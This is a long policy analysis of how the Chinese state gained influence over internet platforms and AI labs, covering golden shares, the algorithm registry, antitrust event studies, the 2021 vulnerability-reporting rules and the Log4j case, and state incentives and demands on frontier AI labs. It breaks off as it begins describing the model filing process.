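The state gained influence at ByteDance by buying a very small stake for the rights that came with it, with little regard for the financial return. In April 2021, three state entities, including a fund connected to the CAC, paid 2 million yuan for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. The unit holds licences for Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. That price valued the whole unit at 200 million yuan, while ByteDance's advertising revenue in China had reached 183.1 billion yuan in 2019, according to Rong and colleagues.

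The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times report, describes those rights based on the unit's charter and bylaws. The state entities could nominate one of three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu had a say over strategy, investment, mergers, the division of profits, and the selection and pay of the top three executives, though the other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters. Wu had much more power over content. The company needed Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as its chief censor, and Wu could chair a "content safety committee" or name its chair.

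According to the same report, a CAC fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary on 4 January 2023. People involved said the aim was tighter control over content at Alibaba's video site Youku and its browser company UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Tencent was still negotiating, and preferred an investor from its home city of Shenzhen to the Beijing fund. Companies evidently cared which part of the state held their shares, since it could be a sympathetic local government or the regulator of their content.

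Officials had used golden shares at private news and content companies since 2015, before the campaign began. Yang and Goh (2021) report that Weibo, the microblogging company, took a similar 1% investment in April 2020 and gave the investor the right to appoint one of three directors. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), the scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that platforms gave up some decision-making power in exchange for streams of news data, a key business asset in a country where news media remain majority state-owned. On this view, companies also accepted golden shares in order to operate in news, and a company without a news or video operation would have less reason to accept one.

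Miszerak goes further, writing that the state acquired a veto over strategic decisions. ByteDance's bylaws support that for the choice of editor but not for business strategy in general. Not every state investment carries such rights. The CAC and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund, whose investments include the AI company SenseTime. Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab* counts more than 40 technology companies in the fund's portfolio and judges that most of these holdings are not golden shares.

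The golden shares remain in place, but they have not protected the companies from penalties. Toutiao and UCWeb, both covered by golden shares, were among the businesses that the CAC penalised over content in September 2025. Either the state-appointed directors could not prevent the violations, or the CAC did not treat having an official on the board as a reason for leniency. ByteDance also found the arrangement awkward abroad. In 2022 it removed its name from the Beijing unit's title to distance its global products from the official on that unit's board, according to two people briefed on the change.

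### What regulators saw and what the public saw

The clearest change in disclosure came from regulations that took effect in March 2022. They covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a user sees, and required companies to register any that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC published the first 30 registrations that August, including ones from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

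Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost nothing useful in them. Most ran to a single page with short answers under six headings. Weibo's entry for its list of trending searches amounts to this formula:

popularity = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate

It doesn't give the weights, define the interaction rate or explain how Weibo removes or promotes topics. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed it.

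Sheehan and Du inferred from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies gave the CAC considerably more. On one form, companies had to list the name and source of every open-source or self-built data set behind the algorithm and state whether the inputs included biometric or other personal information. On another, they had to submit a security self-assessment as a PDF. Further pages had titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual did not show the questions on them. Companies apparently did not have to hand over code or give officials direct access to their systems, although some observers had assumed they did.

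The registry gave officials more information, but not necessarily more understanding. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees used metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Writing in The Wire China a few months after the first registrations, Creemers thought the authorities had still not made clear how they would oversee the system. But Sheehan and Du thought even a skeletal inventory could help officials work out which questions to ask next, since before the registry they "didn't know what they didn't know". The registry later expanded to generative AI, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* finds leading scholars divided over whether it works there as a register or a licence.

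The self-assessment went only to the government, which alone had the authority to decide what counted as a risk. Sheehan and Du contrast this with model cards, short documents in which some AI developers describe a model's purpose, performance and limits for both experts and ordinary readers. A model card may compare how well a system works for different groups of people, which China's registry did not invite citizens to judge for themselves.

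The companies also disclosed more to the public, though the increase was smaller than the number of new documents might suggest. In 2023 the CAC fined Tencent over illegal and pornographic content on its messaging service QQ and warned it about WeChat. In response, Tencent published basic information on how it enforced its content rules and monthly "crackdown" reports on illegal material. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) credits Chinese companies with real gains in openness but notes that Tencent's reports omitted how much content it had acted on. Without that figure, readers cannot compare months or tell whether enforcement became stricter.

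Corporate reports also moved towards official language. JD.com first reported on sustainability in 2020, with an emphasis on good works. By 2021 it presented itself as a key company in the "new real economy" and stressed responsible consumption, in line with national policy, according to Teneo's *Net Gains* (2023). Teneo, a consultancy, takes this as a sign that reporting had matured. It may equally show that JD.com had learned which phrases officials liked, and both could be true.

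The companies that felt exposed adopted "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's slogan for reducing inequality, within days, but the great majority of listed firms did not. Bloomberg searched the statements that companies filed with the Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges in the last two weeks of August 2021. At least 73 companies had used the phrase, including Meituan and the insurer Ping An, according to Business Standard's *Chinese firms rush to embrace 'common prosperity' slogan* (2021). That was less than 2% of the more than 4,000 companies surveyed.

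### Pledges and investment priorities

The platforms promised very large sums in support of "common prosperity". On 18 August 2021, a day after Xi's speech on the subject, Tencent said it would double its funding for social causes to 100 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Chinese tech giants face uncommon conundrum amid call for 'common prosperity'*. Alibaba promised $15.5 billion in early September. MarketBeat's *China's Alibaba promises $15.5 billion for anti-poverty work* (2021) gives Alibaba's profit for the previous quarter as $7 billion, so the pledge equaled more than six months of profit at that rate. It was also more than five times the antitrust fine Alibaba had received in April. Pinduoduo, another online retailer, promised $1.5 billion for farming and rural projects.

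Miszerak puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and treats the pledges, like the fines, as a way of extracting wealth from the platforms. Heeks counts the pledges among the campaign's symbolic effects, and wrote in mid-2023 that it was still unclear whether the campaign had reduced any of the inequalities it was supposed to address. A company can also meet such a pledge by counting projects it would have paid for anyway, or by spending the money on ventures that help its own business, such as bringing rural suppliers onto its platform.

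Officials soon had less reason to check. In a ChinaFile exchange, Bulman observed that 2022 "was not kind to common prosperity", with no major policy announcements, fewer prominent mentions in speeches and cuts in local social spending.

The shift in investment towards chips, cloud computing and AI has lasted longer. Heeks argues that the state wanted resources to move from e-commerce and social media to AI, chip production and quantum computing, both between companies and within them. It disciplined Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as platforms but largely left alone, and even supported, their work on these technologies. A company that wanted to grow without attracting SAMR's attention therefore had good reason to invest in them.

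The campaign's role in this shift is harder to judge. Alibaba had been building its cloud business for years, and American export controls gave every large Chinese technology company a reason to secure its own supply of chips. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, internet companies worldwide redirected money to AI, including many that had never dealt with a Chinese regulator. The campaign probably made the shift easier by lowering the expected return on the alternatives, but the companies would have had strong commercial reasons to make it anyway.

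### What the quantitative studies found

Share prices give the most precise evidence. An event study estimates what a company's shares would have done without some piece of news, usually from their past relationship with the market, and subtracts this from what they actually did. The difference is the abnormal return, and researchers add it up over a window of several days:

cumulative abnormal return = sum of (actual return − expected return)

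If Alibaba fell 10% in a week when the market's movement implied a fall of 2%, its cumulative abnormal return would be −8%.

Khoo and colleagues applied this to the two main announcements in the Alibaba case. When SAMR announced its investigation in December 2020, the abnormal loss was between 8.6% and 18.2% in Hong Kong and between 8.3% and 13.9% in New York, depending on the specification. When SAMR announced the record fine in April 2021, Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York. In Europe and the United States, fines usually push shares down. Khoo and colleagues argue that Alibaba's investors had imagined something worse. Chinese law gave them little guidance on how SAMR would set the fine, so the announcement removed that uncertainty, even though the fine was huge.

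*Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern in daily data from 2010 to 2022 on platforms listed in Hong Kong and the United States. Opening an investigation in China hurt the target's market value, and closing it helped. American platforms' market value reacted much less to American and European antitrust actions, which take longer and have outcomes that are harder to predict at the start. Zhao, a co-author, gives a seven-day abnormal loss of 8.5% for Alibaba, near the bottom of the range that Khoo and colleagues report.

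Huang and colleagues find that the investigation raised the value of Alibaba's rivals, while Khoo and colleagues find gains for some rivals and no significant change for others. (Zhao's summary prints the rivals' seven-day change as −12%, but describes and charts it as a rise.) Both teams find that when SAMR fined Alibaba, investors marked down other platforms that might be next. JD.com had a negative abnormal return around the announcement, even though SAMR was punishing its main rival for excluding it.

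Khoo and colleagues put Alibaba's abnormal loss over the whole investigation at 17% to 25%. The fine equalled 1.8% of that loss, or 4.2% of the loss from the two announcements alone, compared with 16% in the EU and 13% in the United States. A fine of $2.78 billion thus implies total losses of roughly $154 billion on the long measure and $66 billion on the short one. But JD.com, which was supposed to benefit from the case, had an abnormal loss of 17% to 20% over the same period, so much of Alibaba's loss on the long measure must have come from something that hit both companies.

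SAMR opened the case on 24 December 2020, and two days later the financial regulators summoned Ant, in which Alibaba owned a large stake. Any one-week window includes both events, so the short windows can't separate their effects.

To estimate what Alibaba's profitability would have been without the case, Khoo and colleagues built a "synthetic Alibaba", a weighted mix of similar companies that together tracked its profitability beforehand. The 7% to 9% drop in gross margin is the gap between the real company and this mix. The method needs comparison companies that faced the same economy but escaped the campaign, and few large Chinese platforms escaped it. The estimate also rests on one targeted company in one industry.

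#### Venture investment and new companies

Rong, Sokol and colleagues asked in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* whether restraining the giants made room for start-ups. They compared 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence with 127 where none did. Using the difference-in-differences method, they measured how each group changed after the platform guidelines of February 2021. Relative to the other industries, monthly investments in the 41 platform industries fell 22.66% and the number of new companies fell 17.37%. Most of the decline in investment was in seed and other early funding.

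The averages behind the comparison are in an earlier draft of the study, which covers the twelve months before the guidelines and the twelve months after. They exclude the six platforms' own investments.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
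| New companies, platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

The small fall in investment in platform industries was not statistically significant. About four-fifths of the gap arose because investment elsewhere grew. This is consistent with investors avoiding the platforms' industries during a boom, which is a milder effect than the campaign destroying existing funding. If investors moved money from one group to the other, the method counts each move twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. But the formation of new companies fell by half in the platform industries and by a third elsewhere, so something besides antitrust was clearly discouraging founders.

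Rong and colleagues found that the two groups had moved in parallel before the guidelines, and that the effect disappeared when they assigned the "platform" label to 41 industries at random, 500 times over. The random assignments can show that the result is not a fluke of the data, but not that antitrust caused it, because any other shock to the actual 41 platform industries would produce the same pattern. Those industries include school tutoring and video games, which officials were restricting under separate policies. The study is therefore best read as an estimate of the whole campaign's effect on the platforms' surroundings, with some allowance for the economy.

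None of these studies measures innovation directly. Rong and colleagues come closest. They found that new companies in the affected industries became less likely to resemble the big platforms, perhaps because founders were avoiding business models that could attract a regulator. This does not show whether founders invented more or less as a result. The draft also left out industries that the "Made in China 2025" plan supported, such as advanced information technology and robotics, so its figures cannot show whether venture money moved from platforms to chips.

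### Why the causes are hard to separate

The campaign coincided with several other shocks, most of which hurt consumer internet companies in particular. The pandemic helped these companies at first. People under lockdown shopped, studied and played games online, which made 2020 an unusually good year for platforms, but further lockdowns reduced spending in 2022. In the draft by Rong and colleagues, the year before the guidelines is almost exactly the first year of the pandemic, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal.

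The property slump, which became acute in the second half of 2021 when the developer Evergrande ran out of money, made households feel poorer. Online shops and the advertisers that pay for free apps depend on household spending far more than makers of industrial software do. In a comparison between consumer-facing and other industries, the resulting difference would look like an effect of regulation.

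Pressure from the United States directly lowered share prices. An American law enacted in December 2020, the month SAMR opened the Alibaba case, threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their auditors' work. It affected the New York-listed platforms that the campaign targeted, and it made start-ups that had hoped to list there less attractive to investors. The Trump administration had also taken measures against Tencent specifically. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025) find in an event study that these measures reduced the value of Tencent, other Chinese companies, and firms that Tencent had invested in or that relied on its platform.

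Headline figures for the damage cover periods that include the campaign, the property slump and the threat of delisting, so they don't isolate the campaign's effect. Zhao notes that an index of Chinese internet companies fell 52.2% between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022, and Heeks cites estimates of more than 200,000 job losses at internet companies between mid-2021 and spring 2022. The event studies are the least vulnerable to slow changes such as the property slump because they cover only a few days. However, they measure only what investors expected, and nobody has an equally clean measure of what the companies did.

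### Which demands produced lasting change

Companies changed most reliably when officials named a specific practice and somebody could see whether it had stopped. Exclusivity met both conditions because SAMR described it in detail and the merchants and rivals it hurt had a motive to complain. The transfer of Ma's votes and the rights in ByteDance's bylaws were just as definite, since they were written into legal documents that a company could not quietly ignore.

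The call for common prosperity didn't specify any practice that companies had to change, and they responded with statements and pledges of round sums. The pressure to stop expanding was almost as vague. It had a strong effect for a while, because frightened companies didn't know what was forbidden and stayed well away from anything that might be. Once the fear passed, there was no specific rule to enforce. Vague pressure may produce a larger response than specific pressure at first, as Tencent's divestment of its JD.com stake suggests.

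The specific demands had other advantages, so their results can't be attributed to precision alone. The order on exclusivity had a statute behind it and a single agency responsible for it, SAMR, which kept asking for reports for three years. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how Alibaba would have behaved if SAMR had issued an equally precise order but not followed up.

The algorithm registry was a harder case. The requirement was specific and is still in force, and the CAC can easily check that a company has filed its self-assessment. But the CAC may not have had the technical knowledge to check whether the assessment is honest or whether it changed how the company runs its algorithm, and the public can't check because the self-assessments aren't published.

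## What happened when the state took control of software vulnerability reports?

The algorithm registry gave regulators information that the public never saw, but companies remained free to tell others about their algorithms. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities go further by setting a deadline for informing the government and limiting whom a finder may tell abroad. They are the closest that Chinese rules come to controlling what an AI lab could reveal about dangerous abilities in its models.

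A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use to break into a system until the maker fixes it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's researchers give makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. Intelligence agencies also want to know about flaws before makers fix them. The American government decides case by case whether to disclose the flaws its own agencies find or keep them secret, but it cannot compel companies to report the flaws they find.

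### Hacking contests before the rules

Chinese researchers began to dominate international hacking contests shortly after 2014, according to Lawfare's *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*. At events such as Pwn2Own, contestants break into widely used products for large cash prizes, and the makers then fix the flaws. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, who ran the security company Qihoo 360, called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". That year the Ministry of Public Security barred researchers from travelling to foreign contests, according to Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023). Chinese teams disappeared from these contests in 2018.

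China then set up its own contests, including the Tianfu Cup. Leaked chat records from the security contractor i-Soon mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for unpatched flaws found at the cup. An Atlantic Council fellow who studied the records told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

The ban stopped researchers from appearing at the contests, but they could still report flaws to foreign companies from home. In The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary says they did so between 2017 and 2021 through bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who find flaws.

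### The 2021 rules

The industry ministry published a first draft in June 2019, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) reproduces in English. The rules therefore predate the campaign against internet companies. The ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the final version in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Its main provisions are:

- A company that provides a hardware or software product must report vulnerabilities in it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. The report must cover the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do.
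- If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier immediately.
- Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the maker offers a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must consult the maker and apply to the two ministries, which decide.
- Researchers may not publish tools made for exploiting a flaw, and during "major national events" they need police consent to publish anything about vulnerabilities.
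- Researchers may not give undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

Accounts of the rules differ on who has to report. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover, but the text of the rules obliges providers to report and only "encourages" other finders to do so. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, applies the two-day deadline to network operators, although the article on operators only requires them to verify and repair flaws.

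In practice the difference may be small. Cary and Del Rosso point out that an independent researcher who finds an unpatched flaw may tell the maker, and a maker that does business in China must then tell the ministry. The government receives the report either way, unless the researcher stays silent or the maker has no Chinese operations.

CAICT, which tests AI models, is one of four bodies that oversee the industry ministry's platform. The platform passes reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to China's national computer emergency team. The team runs an older database, whose partners include a known military contractor and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. A report meant to help defenders can therefore reach people who hack for the state. Cary and Del Rosso show that this route exists, but they did not trace an individual flaw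 along it.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and developers had built it into thousands of products. In 2021 it had a flaw that let an attacker take control of a system by getting it to log a specially written message. American analysts gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description and a working example of a flaw in Log4j, which the foundation maintains. Apache's volunteers worked on the fix in public. On 9 December Chen warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, and Apache released the fix the next day.

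A third party told the industry ministry about the flaw on 9 December, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after Chen's email. The Chinese embassy gave that date to an official American inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

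On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The suspension would last six months, and the ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership based on what Alibaba had corrected. This was a mild penalty next to the 18.2 billion yuan antitrust fine that April. But membership amounted to official recognition of a company's skill in handling threats, so losing it could cost Alibaba Cloud business, according to South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. (Alibaba owns the newspaper.)

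The ministry published no statement, and it is still unclear whether its legal basis was the new rules or a clause in the partnership agreement. In *Dragon tails*, an Atlantic Council study, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous source who thought the agreement was more likely, but they consider the rules equally applicable. The Chinese government gave the American board a statement about Log4j but did not answer its question about sanctions.

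On the public evidence, China punished Alibaba for failing to tell the ministry promptly, not for telling foreigners first, as some accounts suggest. The rules allow a researcher to warn a foreign maker and require a provider to warn the supplier of a faulty component at once. Alibaba could have complied by reporting the flaw to both the ministry and the software's maker. Even so, an engineer who followed normal professional practice had brought trouble on the company, and the board feared that others would hesitate to disclose flaws in the same way.

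The case does not show that Chinese state hackers benefited from early access. The board examined classified and unclassified material and found one burst of activity before 9 December, which looked like someone testing Chen's example. If the ministry first heard of the flaw on 9 December, it had almost no head start.

### Did Chinese researchers stop warning foreign companies?

Software makers usually name the outsiders who report flaws to them. Scott and colleagues collected these credits from Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat, VMware and F5, then checked whether Chinese credits fell at three points: July 2020, when a draft law first mentioned the reporting duty; July 2021, when the final rules appeared; and September 2021, when they took effect.

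Apple and VMware had no significant change at any of these points, and F5 had never credited a Chinese organisation. At Red Hat, Chinese credits fell sharply in April 2017, long before the rules, and began to recover in August 2020.

Microsoft's monthly credits to Chinese organisations, by contrast, dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. Scott and colleagues used a model based on the credits to everyone else to estimate that Chinese organisations would otherwise have received about 27 a month. The actual average was about 11, a shortfall of 61% (95% interval 37% to 86%).

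The totals by company point to a cause other than the rules:

| Credited by Microsoft | Before July 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All Chinese companies | 1,090 | 230 |

The two periods may differ in length, so the totals are only roughly comparable. But Qihoo 360 accounts for nearly all of the sudden drop, and the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies, on 5 June 2020. Tencent's credits fell a few months later, while Baidu's and Alibaba's had stopped around early 2019. Credits for Chinese companies outside these four rose from 154 to 200, although a general fear of Chinese regulators should have affected them too.

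Scott and colleagues conclude that the American listing, rather than Microsoft's bounty cuts, was probably the main cause of the drop. Three-quarters of Qihoo's recent findings concerned a type of flaw for which Microsoft still paid well, and the second round of cuts came after the drop. Credits with no identified company rose by about as much as the Chinese ones fell, so Microsoft may also have kept receiving some of Qihoo's work without naming the company.

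The study was too early to settle the effect of the 2021 rules. Its Microsoft figures cover only about half a year after the rules took effect, and a credit can appear long after the report it acknowledges. Later evidence is mixed. Cary and Del Rosso describe a foreign company that obeyed the rules and reported its own flaws to the ministry. The company saw a significant decrease in reports from China and received nothing from the ministry about flaws that others had found in its products. They know of this case through their own work, and outsiders cannot check it.

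Cary and Del Rosso also looked at the emergency team's public database of flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. The database gained a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They argue that the equipment's makers were probably not hearing about the flaws at all. The team may have been waiting for fixes before publishing, as the rules require, but Cary and Del Rosso argue that fixes would eventually have produced new entries.

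On the other side, Chinese researchers earned $4.2 million on one bug-bounty platform in 2021, or 10% of what American companies paid out there, though the rules were in force for only four months of that year. *From World Champions to State Assets*, published in War on the Rocks, offers stronger evidence. It reports that teams from Cyber Kunlun, OPPO and Ant Group became top contributors to Microsoft, Android and Apple. It also stresses that much of the country's best work comes from a few people. A few researchers changing employers could therefore move the national figures as much as a new law could.

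The evidence that the state gained information is stronger. A separate database run by the Ministry of State Security had 15 supporting companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from its membership requirements that these companies must supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. Joining is voluntary, so the state has attracted companies as well as compelling them.

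### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like a vulnerability report, a test showing that an AI model can help with a cyberattack is useful for both defense and attack. The developer can use it to add protections, and an attacker can use the details to get the same help from the model. An intelligence agency would want the result for either purpose, especially before foreign governments learned of it. Chinese officials would therefore have similar reasons to those for vulnerability reports to ask for such findings first and restrict their spread.

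In cybersecurity, the two kinds of finding already overlap. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The total is evidence of a dangerous ability, and each vulnerability falls under the 2021 rules. Z.ai can announce the total, but it may not publish unrepaired flaws or give the list to a foreign safety institute that wants to check the result. It may only tell each maker about the flaws in that maker's own products.

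In June 2026, Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, presented a bug-finding model as China's answer to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws at scale. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, reports that Zhou claimed 3,432 discoveries, of which the government had confirmed 105. Official confirmation helps sell the product, which gives a company a commercial reason to report flaws to the state.

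The rules evidently still leave room for some joint publication with foreigners, even on sensitive subjects. On 30 November 2026, researchers at universities in Finland and China published 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technology meant to protect data against future computers. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find the weaknesses, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

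Outside cybersecurity the comparison is weaker. The ministry's platform has a set form and a two-day deadline, but there is no equivalent for a lab that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen. CAICT tests models and publishes anonymised results, but this does not oblige labs to report their own findings. A deadline would also be hard to define. One working example can usually demonstrate a software flaw, but a model's ability to help with a pathogen is a matter of degree, and how much of it testers find depends on how hard they try to draw it out.

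Chinese AI labs also often have no foreign maker to warn. Chen could write to Apache because Apache maintained Log4j, but a lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is itself the maker. The outsiders who could most use a warning are rival developers, foreign governments and people running copies of the model. If officials extended the 2021 rules to AI unchanged, the exception for foreign makers would not cover any of these groups.

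The ban on publishing before a fix would also work differently for open-weight models. Apache could release a new version of Log4j, and users could install it. A lab cannot recall an open-weight model, so a rule that required a fix first might prevent it from ever publishing a finding about one.

Officials could control AI findings without new rules, because a few labs do most of the frontier work and regulators can summon them individually. They could also restrict travel by AI staff, as they did with hackers who entered contests. The vulnerability record suggests that such pressure would reliably lead labs to tell the state more. It gives much less reason to expect labs to stop talking to foreigners altogether, especially if they have customers or reputations to protect abroad.

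## What does the state give its leading AI labs, and what does it demand?

No Chinese lab holds a formal title as the country's champion in general-purpose AI. The government gave out titles between 2017 and 2019, but for narrower uses of AI. Since then it has shown favour through invitations, money and permissions, which it can withdraw without saying so publicly.

### The national team and its successors

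In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November the science ministry chose four companies to run "open innovation platforms", and people soon called them the national team. The ministry assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei, JD.com, Xiaomi and Qihoo 360.

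Each company with the title was supposed to open its tools to smaller developers in its field. The American analyst Gregory Allen wrote in 2019 that the title also gave the first five companies a privileged position in setting technical standards and some assurance that state-owned companies would not compete with them.

None of the fifteen fields was large language models. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has an old title, but it is for traffic and city data. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. No public list names any lab as a champion for its current work.

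DeepSeek's official standing rests on public gestures by China's leaders. Less than a month after Premier Li Qiang's symposium, Liang Wenfeng was in the audience on 17 February 2025 when Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Lei Jun of Xiaomi was among the speakers. Jack Ma also attended, a little over four years after regulators stopped Ant's listing, and many investors took his presence as a sign that the campaign against platforms was over. The meeting gave nobody any legal rights, but ministries, banks and local governments could see from it which companies the leadership approved of.

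### What the labs receive

Frontier labs need computing power more than anything else, and much of the state support for it comes from local governments. Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, along with smaller sums for using models and buying training data. Vouchers help small developers most, because a frontier lab's computing bills are much larger.

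Some labs received state capital well before DeepSeek did. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai. Moonshot's recent investors include the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Public bodies also adopt the labs' models. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in early 2025, local governments hurried to install it, and Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on it. This brought DeepSeek prestige but not necessarily revenue, since anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Z.ai, which sells customised systems to institutions, has more to gain from government contracts.

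Permission to list on a stock exchange is worth more than most of these subsidies. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, and each raised more than half a billion dollars. Mainland companies need clearance from China's securities regulator to list there, so officials decide whether a lab can raise money from the public and whether its existing investors can sell their shares on the market.

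The state also defends the labs against foreign accusations. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware (Caixin Global, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

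### Chips, ownership and the Manus deal

In return, officials want the labs to help replace foreign technology. After DeepSeek released R1, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Financial Times. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The attempt delayed the model, and it is one of the few cases where a political request visibly set back a lab's research.

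Pressure to use Chinese chips increased in autumn 2025. In September the CAC reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces offered data centres up to half off their electricity, but only if they used Chinese chips.

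Officials made exceptions when the labs' needs were urgent. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy several hundred thousand of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, and had given DeepSeek conditional approval. A lab may therefore depend on Beijing for access to foreign chips and for subsidies on domestic ones.

The state's other main demand concerns ownership. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking travel, has Chinese founders and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. During the review, officials reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In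 April, the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

The company was legally foreign by then, and Meta had already announced the purchase. Beijing evidently cared more about where the technology and people had come from than where the company was registered. This intervention was stronger than most of the platform cases. Regulators had made Ant restructure and fined Alibaba, but they had not reversed a sale between a Singapore company and an American one.

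Many Chinese start-ups have a holding company overseas, which makes it easier to take foreign money. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that soon after the Manus reversal, Moonshot and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai considered moving their incorporation to China. The securities regulator had signalled that it was less likely to approve listings by companies incorporated overseas.

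Moonshot unwound its overseas holding company and then applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to Osawa in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. China Money Network puts the planned share sale at $3 billion and the company's valuation at $50 billion. On 10 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

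Moonshot changed its legal structure after the securities regulator's signal, without a fine or, as far as anyone has reported, an individual order, because it wanted something that only officials could give. The change will be hard to reverse, like the transfer of Jack Ma's votes at Ant. TechNews' *中國醞釀對 DeepSeek 和月之暗面 AI 模型收緊管控* (2026) relayed in July that Beijing has considered extending its control to the models themselves.

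### How a model gets permission to launch

The filing duty comes from the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, and TC260's Basic Security Requirements of February 2024 supply the numbers. The process runs roughly as follows:

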